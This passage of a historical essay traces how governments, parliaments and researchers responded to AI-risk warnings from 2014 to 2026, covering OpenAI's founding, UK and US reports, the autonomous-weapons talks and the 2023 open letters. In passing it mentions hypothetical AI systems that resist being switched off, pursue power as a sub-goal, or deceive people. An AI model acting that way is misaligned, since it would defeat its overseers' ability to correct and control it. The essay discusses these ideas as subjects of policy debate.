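The most consequential result of these years was the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sutskever as research director. Its backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift for safety research. In its founding statement, OpenAI said it aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for investors. It also warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used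 incorrectly", a phrase that covers both loss of control and misuse.

OpenAI intended to build advanced AI itself. Love (2016), a sceptic, missed this main point when he described the new organisation as a billion-dollar company to prevent an evil AI from ending humanity. OpenAI also planned to share its papers and code, so that no single company would control the technology. This was attractive to anyone worried about a monopoly. But those worried about misuse would see a powerful dual-use technology going to everybody, and those worried about loss of control would see more people working on it with less time to be careful. OpenAI later became much more secretive. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

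Critics use this history to argue that the warnings bring the danger closer. People who hear that superintelligence could be the best or worst event in history learn that it is dangerous, but also that it may be possible and that whoever builds it first will matter enormously. If they think someone careless will build it anyway, they have a reason to build it first. Each new laboratory founded for this reason makes the others hurry.

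There is good evidence that people did reason like this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. The e-mail came out years later in a lawsuit between them. In 2023 Altman wrote publicly that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have said this partly to tease a critic, but he was in a position to know whether it was true.

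Defenders of the warnings reply that advanced AI was coming anyway. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before Hawking or Musk made their famous statements. Omohundro attributed the recent successes to cheap computing power and plentiful data, neither of which depended on philosophers. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its language models, while trying to improve translation. Defenders add that if companies were going to build AGI anyway, it was better that some of them employed people like Christiano. And Russell had asked researchers to change what they were aiming at, not to start another company.

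The reply is convincing against the claim that the warnings created the effort to build AGI, because the money was already coming. It is less convincing about speed. Google had capable language models of its own but held them back from the public until ChatGPT's success pushed it to release them, so OpenAI probably did bring the race forward, perhaps by a year or two. Those who wanted work on safety to start at once had argued that it would take several decades, so by their estimate losing even a year mattered.

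## 2014 to 2018: how parliaments, governments and the United Nations responded

On 12 October 2016, a House of Commons committee published a report on robotics and AI, the White House published one on preparing for AI, and *Wired* posted an interview in which its editor asked President Barack Obama about Musk and Bostrom. Two years had passed since Musk's remark about the demon, enough time for officials to read the longer arguments and question people who understood them. Most officials acknowledged the danger briefly and then turned to jobs, bias, privacy and keeping up with other countries.

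### The House of Commons inquiry

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016. The MPs explain in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that they took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Hawking and Musk did not prompt the inquiry. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind in London.

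The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of the first hearing on 24 May, shows that MPs had the warnings in mind. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by citing Musk on "summoning the demon" and asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, how advanced AI really was. Jennings replied that programs for narrow tasks were already on people's phones, while general AI as seen in films was "an extremely long way away". The MPs later discussed *Terminator* and *Star Trek*, and one asked whether engineers could build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Blackwood closed the session by drawing everybody back "from the apocalyptic abyss".

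The next two witnesses were Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that the average expert gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. Blackwood put the 10 per cent estimate to Moyes, along with Hawking's line about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes answered that he had no idea about the future of general intelligence.

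Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and told the MPs not to try to legislate them. But because rules tend to last once they are made, he wanted any new ones to remain workable if AI systems became radically more capable.

The MPs' report devoted one sentence to the long-term danger, quoting Hawking, Russell and their coauthors on the mistake of dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. The MPs neither endorsed nor disputed the warning. Their chapter on ethics covered verification, transparency, bias, privacy and liability. Under verification they mentioned a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent it. DeepMind was working on this with Oxford researchers from Bostrom's institute, which feared machines that resist being switched off. The MPs treated the work as ordinary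 engineering, and it may have received more serious attention as a result than if they had discussed it under a heading about extinction.

The MPs judged it "too soon" for rules covering the whole field, but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, with lawyers, philosophers and members of the public as well as engineers. The commission would advise on principles and on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress.

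The worried researchers can claim some influence here. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the Future of Life Institute had jointly asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of test-tube babies in the early 1980s and led to a permanent regulator. But Jennings, who thought general AI remote, also praised Warnock's commission, and the innovation charity Nesta had a similar plan. Nesta's chief executive complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

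The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day the chairs of a joint project on data governance, quoted by the Royal Society (2017), welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the right principles and regulation. The government never set up the proposed commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose priorities were mainly data ethics and innovation, as its name suggests.

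The press presented a report mostly about skills as a story about robots. Under the headline *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn*, Griffin (2016) explains that Britain had no plan for retraining workers. The interim chair, Tania Mathias, had tried to prevent such coverage, saying in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI has "some way to go" before it resembles *Star Wars*. Even the Oxford Martin School (2016), to which Bostrom's institute belonged, emphasised transparency, bias and accountability when it announced the report.

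### Stanford looks as far as 2030

A month earlier, a panel of 17 had published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had started after chairing the AAAI panel. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) describes how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The panel included Brooks and Etzioni, two of the best-known critics of the warnings.

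The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. Bostrom and Russell could have agreed with nearly all of this. The study covered only 14 years, so it had little bearing on a danger that those warning of it expected around the middle of the century. GeekWire correctly reported this limit, telling readers to put away their Terminator nightmares "at least for the next 15 years". Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* also kept the word "imminent", though its headline was stronger than the panel's finding.

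The panel did look further ahead when it came to money. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* quotes its view that it was "not too soon" to debate how people should share the fruits of an AI-dominated economy. Such an economy would need very capable AI, so it is hard to see why it would be too soon to discuss who stays in control.

### The White House and the president

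The American report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had a much better argument for setting the danger aside. It drew on five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and 161 written responses from the public. It summarised Good's idea of an intelligence explosion accurately and said that the worst outcome would be human extinction. It added in a note that such an explosion might not be possible, since machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed ours. It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

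One of their reasons is that they expected general AI to be far off. They write that private-sector experts agreed it was at least decades away, and the covering letter calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years, meaning by 2036. Other evidence in the report fits less well with that forecast. A note gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, and a later passage, reprinted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), cites a survey in which half the researchers gave at least even odds of general AI by 2040. Those researchers could hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036.

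The officials also argue that the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. Either way, they say, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on more capable systems. If they are right, the government can act without first settling the disagreement between Ng and Russell.

The officials' argument is partly true, because the technical problems of current and far more powerful machines overlap a good deal. A company selling a robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dirt to collect it again wants that fixed this year, and the same fault in a far more powerful machine could be a catastrophe. But the same policy can come with very different budgets. Suppose research on controlling superhuman machines should receive $5 million a year if the fears are groundless and $500 million if they are sound.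 A government spending either amount would be "investing in research on longer-term capabilities". The officials named no figure, so they left open how much to spend, which was the question that mattered most to people who thought the danger neglected.

The White House gave the long term some attention in 2016. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* has a passage on self-improving systems and on matching machines' goals to human values. The companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, assigned an interdepartmental committee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. Researchers had suggested three kinds: a system that can do broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does; a single method that replaces several separate ones; and progress on particular hard problems, above all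 getting a program to apply what it learns in one task to another. Language models later achieved much of the second and third kinds, before any robot could clean a house as well as a person.

Officials received a wide range of views, judging by the public responses that MIRI sampled. AAAI told them that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. In the same letter it asked for public funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions where people could not keep up. Wiener had raised the same worry in 1960. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fear of rogue AI rested on the idea of sentient machines, and that officials should look instead at how people could do harm with AI by mistake or on purpose. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday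 scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The strongest warning in the sample may be from an employee of the aircraft maker Boeing, who wrote that general AI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

Bostrom's institute offered four research topics that it called "shovel ready": interrupting a system safely, setting goals without loopholes, learning what people value, and supervising a system that gets little feedback. The first three had already appeared in the research document of 2015, and the institute added the fourth. These topics were much more practical than anything in the newspapers of 2014, and research laboratories were already working on all four.

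MIRI found the White House report "very promising". Mlot (2016), in *White House*, gave a different impression, with a headline advising people not to worry about killer robots. The White House's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared on 20 December and dealt with jobs.

MIT News describes the *Wired* interview as a conversation between Obama and Joi Ito, who directed a laboratory at MIT. In the extract reprinted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Obama says he has told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile states and groups breaking into computer systems, which he considered "not conceptually different" from their existing cybersecurity work. His example was a self-teaching program whose only job is to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles.

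When Ito said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs and that people could watch for them, Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord, a suggestion Good had already answered in 1970. Obama also said, more seriously, in remarks MIRI quotes, that it would be prudent to have benchmarks showing general intelligence "developing on the horizon", so that our children or grandchildren could see it coming and work out what to do. This plan is reasonable if the signs are clear, the delay after them is long and somebody has the authority to act, but he gave no reason to expect any of these. Futurism's *Obama* reports that he also noted that most people were worrying about their jobs and not about the singularity, which was surely true and is something a president has to care about.

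### The European Parliament and the American governors

The European Parliament came closest to putting the warning into an official text, but removed most of it before adoption. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on legal rules for robots. In one of its opening clauses, she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, this could threaten their control over their own creation and even "the survival of the species". The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The final version of the clause mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

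Most of the resolution concerns who pays when a robot injures somebody. The members asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a European agency for robotics and, eventually, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be liable for damage. In an attached code, they asked designers to include kill switches. The electronic person proposal got nearly all the publicity. In April 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that such a status would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the Commission did not propose the status.

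On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to US governors at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island, in a session mostly about cars, energy and rockets. He said that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and contrasted it with car crashes and faulty drugs, which harm only some members of society. He argued that regulators normally act after something has gone wrong and the public has complained for years, and that this would be too late with AI.

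Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear an entrepreneur ask for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. He asked what the rules would contain besides an order to slow down. Musk replied that a government agency should first find out what was going on in the field, and that rules should follow.

Ducey's question was fair, and Musk's answer was better than his speech. An agency that starts by collecting information is a sensible response to ignorance, and people can support one without taking a view about extinction. But Musk had opened by warning of the end of civilisation, and the governors heard a call for regulation from a man who wanted them to fear something they could not see. None of them seems to have set up such an agency. It was also not obvious why a state should, since the leading laboratories were in a handful of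 places and the problem was at least national.

### Misuse, and the House of Lords

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, gave officials a report on AI risk that they could use. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before and had 26 authors, including several from institutes where researchers worried about superintelligence and others from OpenAI. They deliberately left superintelligence out and considered only harm that people intend, with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They readily called AI dual-use.

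*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argues that AI could reduce the labour attacks require, letting criminals tailor them to many more victims. A criminal who sends the same crude e-mail to a million people fools a small share of them, while one who studies each victim and writes a personal message succeeds more often but can attack only a few. If a personal message takes an hour to prepare and works one time in twenty, the criminal fools two people in a forty-hour week. With a program that writes a thousand equally effective messages an hour, the criminal would fool 2,000 in the same week. People who lack the skill to write such messages could also carry out these attacks. The paper also predicts that AI will make attacks harder to trace and make new kinds possible, such as imitating a particular person's voice.

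They sort the threats by what is under attack:

| Kind of security | Examples | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Personalised fraud; automatic search for flaws in software; feeding false data to a learning system | Work that needed skilled people becomes cheap |
| Physical | Armed commercial drones, alone or in swarms; crashing a self-driving car | The attacker can be far away, and one person can run many machines |
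| Political | Watching a whole population; faked video; propaganda written for each voter | A government or campaign can treat millions of people individually |

The third category is the least like ordinary crime, because the attacker may be the government that would have to outlaw the attack.

The paper's most disputed proposals concerned publication and were framed as questions for research. One was whether a laboratory should assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, and at first share some results only with trusted organisations. Another was whether it should let people use a program on its own computers without giving them the code. Computer security offered a working model, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes once there has been time to repair it. This model suits AI imperfectly, because a software update can fix a flaw in a browser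 but can't undo the harm when voters believe a faked video. The influenza researchers of 2011 had run into the same difficulty, but most AI researchers were used to posting everything online and had never had to think about it.

OpenAI tried this in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. From 2020 it sold access to the next model, GPT-3, over the internet without releasing the model itself. This was one of the options in the report, and it also made commercial sense.

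Officials preferred this report to Bostrom's book because governments already had the tools to deal with misuse. Misuse has a culprit, so a minister can give the problem to the police, the army or the cybersecurity agency. Fraud and hacking already had known victims, and officials could adapt existing statistics and laws. Nobody could point to a case of a machine seizing control, and no department was responsible for preventing one. The report also looked five years ahead, which is about the length of a parliament. None of these reasons shows that misuse is the larger danger.

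The House of Lords took up the report on misuse within weeks. Its committee on AI heard 57 witnesses, including Bostrom, and published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. Like the MPs, the Lords dealt briefly with superintelligence and concentrated on data monopolies, retraining, bias and systems that cannot explain their decisions. They complained that coverage of AI was sometimes sensational, but they discussed the report on misuse at some length. They recommended that applicants for public AI research funding be required to describe how others might misuse the results and what the applicants would do about it.

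They also proposed five principles for a national code. The last, an exception to the usual pattern, holds that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This covers both weapons that choose their own targets and the machines Russell was worried about. The principle is clear, but it doesn't help an engineer whose machine deceives people even though nobody gave it the power to.

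### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

On 14 October 2015 the government of Georgia and the UN's crime and justice research institute held a meeting on security and new technology at UN headquarters in New York. Tegmark and Bostrom spoke, and Bostrom explained to diplomats why a machine much cleverer than people might be hard to control. The meeting was a side event with no power to make decisions. The research institute later opened a small centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, which has worked mainly on crime and policing.

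The negotiations that took place were about weapons, and they began before the open letter of 2015. Diplomats first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and they have been talking ever since. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government can block them.

Most of the difficulty in banning autonomous weapons is defining what the ban would cover. Moyes asked the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to imagine a commander who picks out one vehicle for a weapon to strike, which is plainly human control. If the commander instead names a type of vehicle and a small area, and the weapon strikes whatever fits, there is still some control, but less. If the weapon has a long list of target types and roams a whole region for days, the commander no longer knows where it will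 strike. Human control stops being "meaningful" somewhere between the first case and the last, and Moyes wanted governments to agree where. He added that the laws of war require a commander to judge whether each attack is proportionate, and that nobody is making that judgement in any useful sense if one "attack" can spread over several towns.

The British government told other states in November 2015 that existing humanitarian law was enough, and promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. The Lords found this promise weak because the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". Practically no machine could do that, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons and still build nearly any weapon it wanted. The Lords asked for a definition closer to those of other countries, but the ministry declined to change its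 own.

In 2017 the Geneva talks became a formal group of government experts, which in 2019 agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, among them that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons. Frustrated governments then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In autumn 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked for a binding treaty by 2026. That December the Assembly voted by 152 to 4 that the problem was urgent, with Russia and India among those against. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted again in November 2025, by 156 to 5, with the United States now also opposed alongside Russia.

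In early October 2026 there was still no treaty. The experts' mandate ends with a review conference planned for November, and even a good result there would probably only allow negotiations to begin. Meanwhile, both sides in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves through the last part of their flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person still picks the target in most reported cases, so these drones are near the beginning of Moyes's line, but the signatories of 2015 were right that such weapons would be feasible within years.

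This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty on superintelligence. Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a rule, even though the subject is much easier. The weapons are visible, most governments say they dislike them, and no one has to believe in an intelligence explosion to worry about them. Hardly any governments in these years believed they could lose control of their own AI, but any that came to believe it would have a stronger motive to agree, because a state expects to gain from building an autonomous weapon and would gain nothing from losing control of its AI.

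### Whether the warnings changed policy

Galanos's claim that the famous warnings influenced policy documents is easy to support if being mentioned counts as influence. Blackwood quoted Musk in her first question and Hawking an hour or two later. The White House officials referred to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", and Delvaux's draft reads like a summary of the warnings. Without the warnings, Cotton-Barratt might not have testified.

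It is harder to show that the warnings changed what governments did, because governments had other reasons to take an interest in AI. In March 2016, the month the Commons inquiry opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Economists were predicting that machines would replace large numbers of workers. The British government had named robotics one of its "eight great technologies" in 2013, before Hawking and Musk made their well-known warnings about AI.

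The new bodies also had other work, with the British centre dealing with data ethics and the one in The Hague with crime. Only the American committee had an explicit instruction to watch for general AI, and it reported to an administration with three months left in office.

The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The British research council for engineering had £33.8 million invested in robotics, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, and in April 2018 the British government announced an AI package worth nearly £1 billion, part of it from industry. None of the documents included a sum for keeping control of machines more capable than people. The $7.2 million that the Future of Life Institute distributed in 2015 was still among the largest amounts anyone had announced for that purpose.

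Some public money did go to related problems. In 2016 and 2017 the American military's research agency, DARPA, started programmes on getting learning systems to explain their decisions and on proving that they are safe. Both could appeal to people worried about loss of control and to generals who wanted reliable equipment. The White House officials had predicted this overlap. It let governments do useful work without taking a position on the long-term danger or working out how much more they would need to do if Russell was right.

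## 2023 to 2026: the warnings return with powerful AI systems

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that he regretted his work. His team in Toronto had built the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and much of the AI that companies were selling by 2023 descended from it. Critics could answer earlier warnings from Hawking and Musk by pointing out that one was a physicist and the other a carmaker, but they could not dismiss Hinton as an outsider to the field.

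### The builders change their minds

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton did not think such programs were more intelligent than people, but he thought "they soon may be".

Hinton's main reason for concern was that a company can run many copies of one digital model, and whatever one copy learns, the others can have at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any of them had found out. This argument did not depend on Good's intelligence explosion. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio takes up the argument and adds that speech carries only about 39 bits a second. At that speed, reading out the 100 billion numbers in a large neural network, at 16 bits each, would take about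 1,300 years. A computer link running at 10 billion bits a second copies them in under three minutes.

The advantage is real, but Hinton's description fits how a model is trained better than how it is used. The copies of ChatGPT that answered questions in 2023 had fixed weights, so they learned nothing lasting from one another's conversations. Hinton also acknowledged that GPT-4 was worse at reasoning than a person, despite its extensive knowledge.

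When the BBC asked how harm might come about, Hinton described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which a ruler like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals and one of these turns out to be getting more power. He was describing instrumental convergence, which Musk, Hawking and Gates had all left out of their well-known statements in 2014 and 2015. The same thing could happen without such a ruler, since a well-meaning company might give its machines the same freedom. Hinton did not want development stopped. He expected more benefit than harm in the shorter term, and thought that if Americans stopped, China would get a big lead.

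Bengio's views had changed more. In 2015 he had complained that claims of extreme danger might turn investors and students away from AI. In 2023 he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore AI's dual-use nature, and that he had paid too little attention to loss of control. He had read a book by Russell before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his research. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

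This is better evidence that the danger was neglected than that it was real. Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that AI researchers avoided the subject partly because they had invested their careers in the technology. Bengio, who was one of those researchers, similarly says that people reach for reassuring arguments because it is painful to think their work may be destructive. He adds that the danger seemed too far off to matter, a simpler explanation that Russell had left out.

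Bengio's new dates are harder to accept. He recommends humility, yet he leaves only a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2028 or after 2043. The typical researcher in Grace's survey that year gave even odds of reaching a more demanding milestone by 2047. The difference in milestones explains some of the gap, but a 15-year window is still narrow for a question on which Bengio had just changed his mind by decades.

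### A request and a sentence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which 31,810 people eventually signed. It asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", whereas the institute's cautious 2015 letter had mentioned only "potential pitfalls". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It cited the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care in proportion to its importance, and said that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

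Russell had written in 2014 that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, as did Bengio, Price, Tallinn, Musk and Selman.

The laboratories were to use the six months to agree on safety rules that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody knew how to meet that criminal-law standard for a language model. As precedents for a pause, the signatories cited human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous, a category that includes the bird flu experiments of 2011. The influenza researchers did stop for about a year, but they were few and faced no commercial competition. No leading AI laboratory stopped. Gates declined to sign because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, while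 Yudkowsky thought the request much too weak.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Rees, Tallinn and Gates also signed. The most surprising signatories were Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that considered telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

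The sentence contains no probability, no account of how AI might kill everyone and no proposal, so a biologist worried about terrorists designing a virus with a chatbot and a computer scientist worried about machines that resist correction could both sign it. It compares the priority the risks deserve without comparing how likely they are. But the center announced in its own press release that the "Risk of Extinction from AI" was "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger. Newspapers had similarly overstated Musk's tweet in 2014, whereas here the organisers overstated their own statement.

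### *Nature* against doomsday

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the next day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They pointed out that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

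The question was awkward for Altman, who was building what he had just called an extinction risk. It is less awkward for Russell or Rees, because it does not address what most of those who were worried had believed all along, that dangerous machines may be some way off but safeguards will also take a long time, so work on them has to start before the danger arrives.

Others objected to the subject itself. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton's resignation by warning against science fiction "dressed up as science", and said that experts had been describing AI's present harms for years. A group of AI researchers argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that planning around distant forecasts is impractical because the unknowns multiply so fast. In June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday"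 when AI posed risks today. They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand.

Huw Price, by then retired from Cambridge, and the historian Connelly challenged the journal *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They also had a letter in *Nature* that October, and Price published a longer essay alone in 2024. His safety rule is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse the possible disaster, the smaller the chance that deserves attention. Hospitals already work this way. An emergency department examines many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one person who is having a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Who has to prove their case depends on which mistake would be worse. Price concludes that those who want to set aside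 the risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof.

Price uses commercial aviation as a guide to how much risk is acceptable. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight. He proposes this as a very crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the species. With eight billion people, it would still mean an expected loss of 800 lives. The median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. Even if the researchers exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times the limit.

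Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and lost two crews, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. As with Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, though, people retell cases in which the warning was right. Price also admits that the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built the AI in question.

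He considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities of an AI disaster. He replies that NASA had no large trials either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that his rule would let anyone forbid anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are very far from tiny. Sandberg had raised the same objection with his example of demons. Experts do give such probabilities, but Grace herself calls them rough estimates.

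Price is right that the risk should not have been dismissed. *Nature*'s editors had no evidence that it was anywhere near as low as 1 in 10 million, and mocking the people who raised it did not make up for that. His rule is much less help with the editors' practical question of how much attention a distant risk should get when there are present ones to deal with. The rule also applies to remedies. If stopping AI research might hand the technology to a brutal government, that large possible loss should be taken seriously too, even if it is unlikely. Price wanted one community to study near and distant risks together, partly because decisions made now can limit later choices. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) had also argued for discussing both.

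### Whether the warnings serve the companies

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful, and investors may focus more on its power than on the warning.

Critics described two further ways in which companies might gain, one through more regulation and the other through less. An article in The Conversation noted that many of those calling for regulation worked for established AI companies or had ties to them. Competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research, so costly rules might keep them out of the market. *Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating the industry. Both arguments may be partly right, since a company can want some rules and not others, but critics need to specify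 which rules they mean.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable for it in court. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it, but the governor vetoed it. If OpenAI and Google had warned of extinction to obtain such laws, they would probably not have opposed this one. Their opposition fits better with the charge that the warnings were marketing, since companies can talk about the enormous power of their systems without taking on legal duties. Companies that did not give such warnings also had interests at stake. Meta, for example, gave its models away, so licensing would have hurt it more than most.

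None of this shows whether the danger is real. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces the fear of AI to nuclear war and the films that followed Hiroshima, and I. J. Good did have nuclear war in mind in 1965. But that history doesn't settle the question either, because people who learned to fear technology from nuclear weapons could still be right about AI.

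### Do the warnings distract?

In 2016 people argued about whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but both sides were guessing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans online in February 2024, 3,000 more people in May, half of them British, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

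All participants then rated harms that AI might cause. The first experiment used a single question about whether AI was capable of causing each harm. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

The extinction headlines did what one would expect to opinions about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

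| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are increases, and only the first is clearly more than chance after correcting for the many comparisons the researchers made. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would pass the usual test by luck alone. The fall of 0.42 matters because critics had predicted it and it only just failed the corrected test, but it did not recur in the larger experiment. The reported figures suggest that the true effect in that experiment probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

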